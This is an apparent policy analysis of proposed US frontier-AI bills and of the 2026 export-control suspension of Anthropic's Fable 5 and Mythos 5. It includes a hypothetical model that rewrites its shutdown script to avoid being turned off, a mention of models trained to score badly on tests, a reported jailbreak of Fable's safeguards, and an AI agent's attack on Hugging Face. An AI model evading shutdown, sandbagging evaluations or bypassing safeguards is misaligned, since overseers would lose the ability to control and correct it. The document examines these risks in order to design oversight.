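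The company with $600 million in revenue would get lighter treatment than in June. Say it has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. It must still publish a framework, and it must now register with the under secretary, disclose its main owners and pay a fee. But it is too small to need a licensed auditor, so it hires an ordinary outside auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its own framework. No one has to judge whether the framework is adequate. The bill requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and use generally accepted auditing methods, almost the same wording as the Illinois law that Bullock thought too vague to work. But it forbids payment that depends on the result, and it bars auditor and client from having a financial stake in each other.

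Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, defended the higher thresholds by saying they spare smaller companies needless paperwork. There may also be too few qualified auditors at first to audit every company. But a model's danger comes from what it can do, and this company's model has passed the same compute threshold as the largest companies' models. A company's models can also improve faster than its sales grow.

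The June proposal required CAISI to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if the auditor had warned the company. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, excuses an auditor that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, to report each year on whether there are enough auditors and whether they are independent.

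The bill did not address either complaint about the June draft the way Bullock had hoped. It drops the whistleblower section, although it lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would give them no federal protection if the company found out and fired them. On audits, the bill still sets no express penalty, even for the largest developers, if a developer describes its response, gets a poor opinion from the auditor and changes nothing.

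Some safety advocates still welcomed the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

#### The emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed auditor that thinks a model has reached that point would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

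The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip that step if there were no time. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

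Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose a product for more than a month before a judge looked at the evidence. This gives one official a lot of power, though the secretary would have to send each order to the relevant committees of Congress within three days.

The bill also limits the president. Any federal official, expressly including the president, would have to use this emergency procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue to stop any other attempt. But the limit depends on the reason the government gives. A president who restricted a model to keep it from foreign users, without citing a catastrophic risk, could argue that the rule did not apply.

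The bill is weaker against an administration that does not act. The duty to hire a licensed auditor starts no earlier than one year after Commerce licenses the first auditor with room for a client, so it would never start if Commerce never approved one. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules. Someone might be able to sue if it missed that deadline, but a court would be much less likely to order it to approve a particular applicant. The yearly audits for smaller companies would go ahead anyway, because they do not depend on licensing. The secretary also appoints the under secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill authorizes no money for the job beyond registration fees.

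On the day the bill was introduced, the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Trahan's November revision

Trahan's revision is dated 19 November, 16 days after the election that gave her party both chambers. It keeps state laws that are stronger than the federal rule, adds corrective orders that would require a company to fix inadequate safeguards, and creates an Office of AI Security.

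Corrective orders answer Bullock's complaint about audits most directly. In June, the $600 million company could have rejected its auditor's advice and carried on. Under the revision, the government could order it to make changes without waiting for an imminent catastrophe. That matters because most audits that find problems will probably find ordinary weaknesses, such as a test that misses a dangerous skill or poor protection for model weights. These are much easier to fix early.

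How much this would change for a company of that size depends on the thresholds. At the July bill's thresholds, no licensed auditor would assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate. A yearly auditor would check only whether it is following its own framework. A corrective order is most useful if someone qualified has first looked for the problem. The company's filings would otherwise resemble those in the July bill: a published framework, a report at each release, a yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of internal risk, and incident reports within 72 hours.

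If stronger state laws stay in force, the federal rule sets only a minimum, and the company might have to comply with a stricter state law as well. It would still gain a common baseline and perhaps some shared paperwork, but it would not get the single national standard that Obernolte and Trahan had offered in exchange for audits.

Obernolte publicly endorsed the July bill, saying it would give developers "clear rules of the road". His office also praised its uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's November revision gives up the part of the bargain that Obernolte had worked longest to get, so his support in July is not evidence that he supports the revision. His vote will matter less once Democrats control the House, but Trahan would still need Republicans in the Senate, and an early Republican partner could help her find them.

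### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Two other drafts from the fall of 2026 would also override state laws but rely less on licensed auditors. In September, news reports described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It would also let the government block models.

A duty of care would close a loophole in the House bills, under which a company can do much of what the law requires by filing good paperwork on time. The company would also have to take reasonable care, and complete reports would not be enough to prove that it had. The disadvantage is that nobody knows exactly what reasonable care means for a new kind of model until a regulator or a court decides, and courts often decide after someone has been hurt. Audits can find a problem earlier. The two would work well together,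 since ignoring an auditor's warning would be strong evidence that the company had not taken reasonable care.

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

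Anthropic's bill differs most from the FRONTIER Act in how the government can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary act first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's bill would require the government to go to court and show an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, having lost two models to the June export-control letter, but it would also help any other company facing an official with weak evidence or a political grudge.

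The drawback is a slower response in an emergency. Judges can issue temporary orders very quickly, but gathering evidence that would convince a judge could take longer, especially if the evaluators had not met any government standard and the company disputed their findings.

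## The case for a federal regulator that can stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a developer that has filed the required documents can release a model unless the government finds an emergency. Other members of Congress want officials to be able to step in earlier, and some want the government to write the safety standard models must meet.

Supporters of such a regulator first point out that, under disclosure rules alone, a company could publish a careful safety framework, report honestly that its new model sometimes escapes control, and release it anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and that the government should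 set them because technology companies cannot be trusted to set their own.

A release can also be hard to undo. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order will get all the copies back. The argument is weaker for a model that customers reach only through the company's servers, since the company can switch it off. But such a model could still do a lot of damage in its first few days.

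Congress could let an official halt a dangerous model, or it could make every developer get approval before a release. The two approaches differ most when an inattentive administration does nothing, which would let every model through under the first and hold up every release under the second.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer (D-Va.), Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) wrote the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Beyer said they were still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

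The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test a model before its release and before the company began using it internally. The other new bills rely on private auditors for this work.

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why companies' internal use of models needs attention. The agent that carried it out combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had prompted them to try complex lines of attack. A law that covered only releases would not have applied to the unreleased model. Even the SAFE draft might not have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test. Government evaluators would run similar tests, so they would need strict rules for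 keeping a model contained.

Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. States could go further than the federal standard, a freedom Maloy wants so that Utah can write its own safeguards.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant under such a rule. The class action against OpenAI has raised the question of this liability, and a federal statute could settle it for later victims.

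Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a different liability rule in September 2025. Their AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). A developer could defend itself by showing that it had been careful, which would probably be harder under a rule aimed at unintended actions.

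Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. CAISI would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. If the bill became law after July 2027, Trump would leave office before most of it applied, and the next president's officials would be the first to administer those provisions. Until then, Trump's commerce secretary would hold the emergency power.

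### Limits on the pace of AI research, and a pause

The SAFE draft is the first bill to directly address how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in ...", or bounds on the inputs to developing a model. CAISI could also require them to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

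The sponsors of such limits worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, possibly faster than people can check the results. CAISI might require a company to cap the computing power it uses for training, or to have a human researcher approve each experiment an AI system designs.

Computing power is easier to measure than capability. However, developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a cap on computing power would slow progress without limiting how far it could go. A limit on capability would address the danger more directly, but it would need a test that regulators and companies both accept, and that a company could not cheat on by training its model to score badly.

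Some of the demand for these limits comes from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If those tools still need to be developed, CAISI could not use them yet.

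A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to the same statement. It would have CAISI track how well AI systems research and develop their successors. The tracking would give Congress better information about when a limit was necessary, but the bill would not impose one.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. A pause would be simpler to enforce than the SAFE draft in one respect, because inspectors could more easily check whether a company was training a large model than judge how dangerous the model was. But Congress would still have to decide which systems count as advanced, and a ban on superintelligence would also require some way to predict which training run might produce it.

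Speaker Johnson's objection about losing ground to China is a strong one against a pause that only American companies observe. An agreement with China would answer it if each side could check that the other was complying. Without such an agreement, supporters of a pause have to argue that building these systems first is riskier than letting a rival do so.

CAISI could come close to imposing a pause under the SAFE draft by insisting on very tight bounds. A company would probably challenge that in court, arguing that the power to regulate growth does not include the power to end it.

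### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Drug manufacturers similarly need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new drug.

A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system, but independent verification organizations, the private auditors that the FRONTIER Act also uses, would do the testing. Schiff had been moving toward this position for some months. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) supported putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies. He wanted a law to impose them on every company, "not simply those who agree to do so", and to make companies pace new developments safely. He compared AI to social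 media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting the companies regulate themselves.

Using private testers would spare the government from hiring a large technical staff at once, but the frontier AI industry may be too small to need them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considered the same choice in another proposal for testing before release. It concluded that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private testing industry built from scratch.

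How a licensing law works depends heavily on its grounds for refusal. If a model has to pass a published set of tests, the company can predict the decision and a judge can check it. Both are much harder if an official can refuse approval because a release is not in the public interest. A vague standard like that lets the regulator respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but it also makes it easier to refuse for a bad reason.

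If Congress does not write a special procedure for appeals, the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that governs most federal agencies, applies. An agency normally has to tell an applicant why it refused, and the applicant can sue once the decision is final. The judge reviews whether the agency followed the law and had a reasonable basis, but does not decide from scratch whether the model is safe. Because judges tend to defer to agencies on technical evidence, a company would have its best chance of winning if the regulator had skipped a step or ignored an important test result.

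AI models also change more often than drugs. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and some updates make it much more capable while others only correct its tone. A licensing system has to distinguish between them. If every update needs approval, the regulator will spend most of its time on trivial changes, but if none does, a company could win approval for a weak version and improve it afterward.

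### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced that September, looks like a licensing law at first. No one could release an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the bill's testing duties. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on release until a system met required safety criteria.

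The bill's text requires less. A developer complies by taking part in an Energy Department testing program and handing over what the energy secretary requests. This can include code, training data and model weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done terribly in the tests.

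The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would run classified tests using red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) about as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. Among other things, the program would study whether models can copy themselves, automate AI development or deceive the people operating them.

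The program is mainly a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards and licensing requirements, and it would update that advice every year. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including possible nationalization, if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

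Even so, the energy secretary would gain a lot of influence over companies. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was sure to grow into active regulation. The bill's wording leaves room for that, because it requires developers to "participate in the program" without explaining when participation is complete. An energy secretary could argue that a company has not participated until its tests are finished, and could delay a release by prolonging them.

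### A required off switch

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A company without that ability could owe up to $2 million a day.

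No law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own models, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said in Roll Call. Every company might be expected to have that ability anyway, but a quick shutdown takes preparation, because copies of a model may be running in several data centers and an autonomous agent may have started work on computers that the developer does not own.

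The bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions annually and write rules on which security incidents the law covers. Companies would have to report incidents to the government, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

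After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a company to slow or shut down a model. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill also calls for a graduated response, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), which would give officials milder options than turning a model off for everyone.

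### A model that evades shutdown a week before release

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model in a week. Its testers find that when they try to turn the model off, it sometimes rewrites the shutdown script and keeps running. The company thinks the problem is minor and wants to keep its release date. Assume each bill is in full effect and covers the company.

| Bill | Who could stop the release | On what finding | How fast |
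|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Before release, or by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The model has not earned approval | At once, because release has to wait for approval |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Nobody, if the company cooperates | Only a failure to take part or hand over material | No deadline for the Energy Department to finish its tests |
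| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An emergency, such as loss of control | By emergency order, though perhaps only after release |

The government would first have to find out about this behavior. Under the SAFE draft, its own evaluators would be on site and might discover it themselves. Under the MONITOR Act, the private testers would have to look for it and report it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires a company to hand over information "on request", so the Energy Department might not learn what the company's own testers had found unless it thought to ask, and it would have only a week to work out the right question.

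If officials do find out, the SAFE draft gives them the clearest route to stopping the model. Suppose CAISI has written a standard that a model must accept a shutdown command. If a model refuses the command in a test, it has failed the standard, and nobody has to predict whether it will hurt anyone. But a strict standard could also hold back a fairly harmless model over something it did once in an artificial test.

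Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft lists evading the developer's controls as one source of such a risk. But the shutdown test shows only the evasion. Officials would still have to connect it to imminent mass harm, and they would probably fail.

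The MONITOR Act would stop this release most easily if approval were still pending, since the regulator could wait for an explanation. If the company already had approval, the regulator would need a way to revoke it. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending a license, but the agency can skip those steps when public safety requires it.

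The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to apply because accounts of its trigger differ. Tom's Hardware says Homeland Security could act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, which would rule out an order before release. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, refers to a system that "can cause" such harm, which might include this model. The government could also say that the company lacked a working off switch. But a company that can cut power to the servers may still have one, even if a software command fails to stop the model.

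A federal court could normally review an order under any of these bills, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows lawsuits over final decisions unless Congress rules them out. The court could also suspend the order during the case. Congress can delay that review, as the FRONTIER Act does for its provisional orders. A company's chief executive might get faster relief by appealing to the president, who can fire the secretaries of commerce, energy and homeland security at will.

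### Delay and the advantage to large companies

Opponents argue that federal approval would slow American companies down. Reason said that Hawley's bills would set back AI and the economy. Maloy replies that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use, and that her bill gives them clear rules. Moran, defending the AI Kill Switch Act, said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

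How long a delay lasts depends mostly on when testing starts. Evaluators who already work inside a company can begin before a model is finished, while an outside regulator that first sees the model at the end starts from nothing. If approval took no longer than the 30 days of voluntary access under Trump's June order, it would add little delay for a company that already takes part.

Congress could protect companies from a slow regulator by setting a deadline after which they could release a model even if its review was unfinished. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed includes such a deadline. The institute pointed out that this makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's staffing, because companies can go ahead whenever the office falls behind. Without a deadline, the same staff shortage would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Congress could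 reduce both problems by paying for enough evaluators.

Critics also expect licensing to favor large companies, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford lawyers and months of testing that a new rival often cannot. Vance made this argument in Paris in 2025. Schiff shares some of the concern, and wrote that regulation "should not be used to lock in monopolies". He also said he was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but Vance would probably see their support as a warning sign.

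Thresholds can keep small companies out of the system. The AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue minimum would exempt nearly every start-up. But a threshold doesn't keep the regulator from getting too close to the companies it supervises. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory every day could start to see its problems the way its managers do, and some will hope to work there later. Private testers have a similar problem if they depend on the same few companies for their income.

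Jacobs argues that the government should guard against capture by setting the standards, because "no industry gets to police itself". This addresses the most direct form of capture, where companies write their own rules, but does less to keep evaluators from becoming too friendly with the companies they test. Congress could require evaluators to rotate between companies and to wait before taking a job with one they had tested. Those limits would make hiring harder, since the people best able to test a frontier model can earn far more by building one.

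### Whether the government can judge a model

The strongest practical objection is that officials may not understand what they are approving. Companies know more about their own models than any outsider, and the models still sometimes surprise them. In the shutdown case, an evaluator would have to decide whether the model was resisting or had misread its instructions, and then whether the company had fixed the problem or had only taught the model to behave during tests.

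The bills deal with this in different ways. The SAFE draft puts government staff where they can watch a model being built, and Jacobs says its rules can adapt as the technology changes. The MONITOR Act brings in outside specialists. Hawley and Blumenthal would spend the first year collecting test results before recommending permanent rules. That is sensible if officials know too little, but it means a bad result has no consequences. Their bill also provides no new money, so the Energy Department would have to take staff and computing from other work.

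Lieu and Moran's proposal requires the least from government experts. Officials can ask a company to demonstrate that it can turn a model off, and they don't need a theory of how the model thinks. Deciding when to order a shutdown is harder, but officials can observe an emergency such as an attack in progress. If they wait for one, though, the order may come after the damage has begun.

The lack of expertise also weakens the argument for leaving safety to voluntary promises. If officials cannot judge a model, they cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. The company will still decide whether to release the model, with the same gaps in knowledge and a financial interest in the answer. I don't expect a new regulator to be good at this in its first year, but even an imperfect second opinion seems better than letting the company decide alone.

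### Political misuse

A president could also use a licensing power to reward friends and punish critics. If companies need approval to release a model, an official can hurt one just by delaying an answer. A halting order at least requires the government to name a danger, which a court can then examine. Favoritism is harder to challenge. If a regulator approved a dangerous model because its maker was close to the White House, rivals and worried citizens might struggle to show the direct injury that federal courts require before hearing a case.

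These bills would all give the decision to cabinet departments rather than to an independent commission, whose members a president traditionally could not fire at will. Democrats who support them would be giving new powers over AI companies to an administration they distrust, at least until January 2029.

Lieu replies that the government already stops models, but without proper rules. He points to the June export-control letter, which he calls a "blunt trade instrument" not designed for AI emergencies. The letter had no defined risk thresholds and gave officials no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. The SAFE draft's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" with due process for the companies.

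This is a good reply to people who think Congress can keep the president out of this by refusing to pass a law. A statute can make officials state their reasons, limit how long an order lasts and give the company a hearing. But these protections help only if officials have to use the statute. A president who can choose between a new procedure with hearings and an old trade power without them will often prefer the old one. A licensing law would therefore need a clause like the FRONTIER Act's, which makes the new procedure the only one allowed, but with fewer ways around it.

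## Does the president already have enough power, or too much?

The "blunt trade instrument" that Lieu criticized is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline within hours, which supports Trump's claim that he already has great power over AI companies. But officials gave the models' developer, Anthropic, no detailed written reasons, and the Act may not cover what they did.

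### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said the government had known the release date and had not objected.

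Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, until further notice. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the order was necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it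 shut both models off for everyone that night.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warned that a business could break such an order without anyone logging in to the model, because the business's internal tools may automatically send the model requests from foreign employees.

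The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, defending the government, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow trick that mostly consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and said it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

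Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model tested could do that too. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in these results, but the government did not publish evidence against them. If the results are right, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere.

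Officials had another concern that fits export law better. They thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong people, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

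Besides a better filter, the administration got Anthropic's promise to give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their research. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. People who think existing law is enough can fairly point out that this took less than three weeks and no vote in Congress.

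The companies had strong reasons to cooperate. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk that officials could turn off its models at any time threatened that plan. However, a deal with one company does not establish what the others must do. Developers still don't know how serious a jailbreak has to be before Commerce acts. Bullock thinks the government was caught by surprise and had to improvise, which he considers a good reason to legislate even if the order was justified.

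### How an export letter can stop a model

The Export Control Reform Act lets the president control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations.

Those rules treat some information as technology, so a company can export it without sending anything abroad. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian on a work visa studies a controlled chip design in Texas, the law treats the design as exported to Canada. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

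BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, often after asking for comments. An "is informed" letter is much faster. BIS confidentially tells one company that certain transactions now need a license, and the requirement applies immediately. It had used this method before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One, the regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers exports that would help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 act and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

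Neither the regulation nor the statute fits the order easily. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country and did not identify any use by military intelligence. The statute sets out a process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

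In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) defends the order as the export system working as designed. Export controls have long covered intangible technology, and Loveless considers it prudent to stop a possible leak before settling the technical dispute. This is a good argument for letting officials act quickly, but it assumes that using Fable 5 was an export.

### Is using a model an export?

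Suppose a Canadian engineer in Seattle, on a work visa, asks Fable 5 to check some code. She gets text back, but the model weights stay on a server. If Anthropic sent her the weights, it would almost certainly be exporting technology, but it is much less clear that sending her an answer counts as an export.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that there is no deemed export when an engineer never sees a model's weights, design or source code, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Its deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

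The government could reply that a foreign company might ask a model an enormous number of questions and use the answers to train its own, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But distillation is slow and indirect, like recovering source code from object code, so BIS would have to explain why it treats distillation differently from recovering source code.

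Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's answers can themselves be "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify, but a soup recipe would not. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch the dangerous ones.

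The government's past reading of its own regulations is a problem for it. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It also held that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server if they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed this exception in November 2026, but it described the new rule as covering remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS 2026).

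In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered such use. A judge would probably give the House's vote limited weight, since one chamber cannot change the meaning of a 2018 law and Congress sometimes passes a bill just to remove doubt. BIS's statements are better evidence that the June order went too far.

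If the bill became law, it would give a future order like June's a much stronger legal basis. But giving BIS power over remote use would not by itself require officials to explain an order or limit how long it lasts. Members who object to how Lutnick used the power would have to write those protections separately.

### Why a court may never decide

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can't challenge those decisions through the ordinary kind of lawsuit against an agency. The company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or went plainly beyond what the statute allows.

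The claim about the statute is very hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had placed on a restricted list. In a 2025 nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football. A challenger would probably have to show that Commerce obviously misread the word "release", and lawyers still disagree about what the word covers.

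Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Its customer Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to throw out the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded both the export statute and the law on emergency economic powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026).

Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and there is no reported ruling on whether they were legal. A judge may well find nothing left to decide, although courts sometimes still rule on a dispute that is likely to recur and would always end before they could review it. If the judge declines to rule, officials could issue another such letter before any court had ruled on the first.

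### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with the same company, Anthropic, better illustrates what happens when a court can review the government's decision. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

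On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

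Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticizing them and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after the ban, which suggested to her that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

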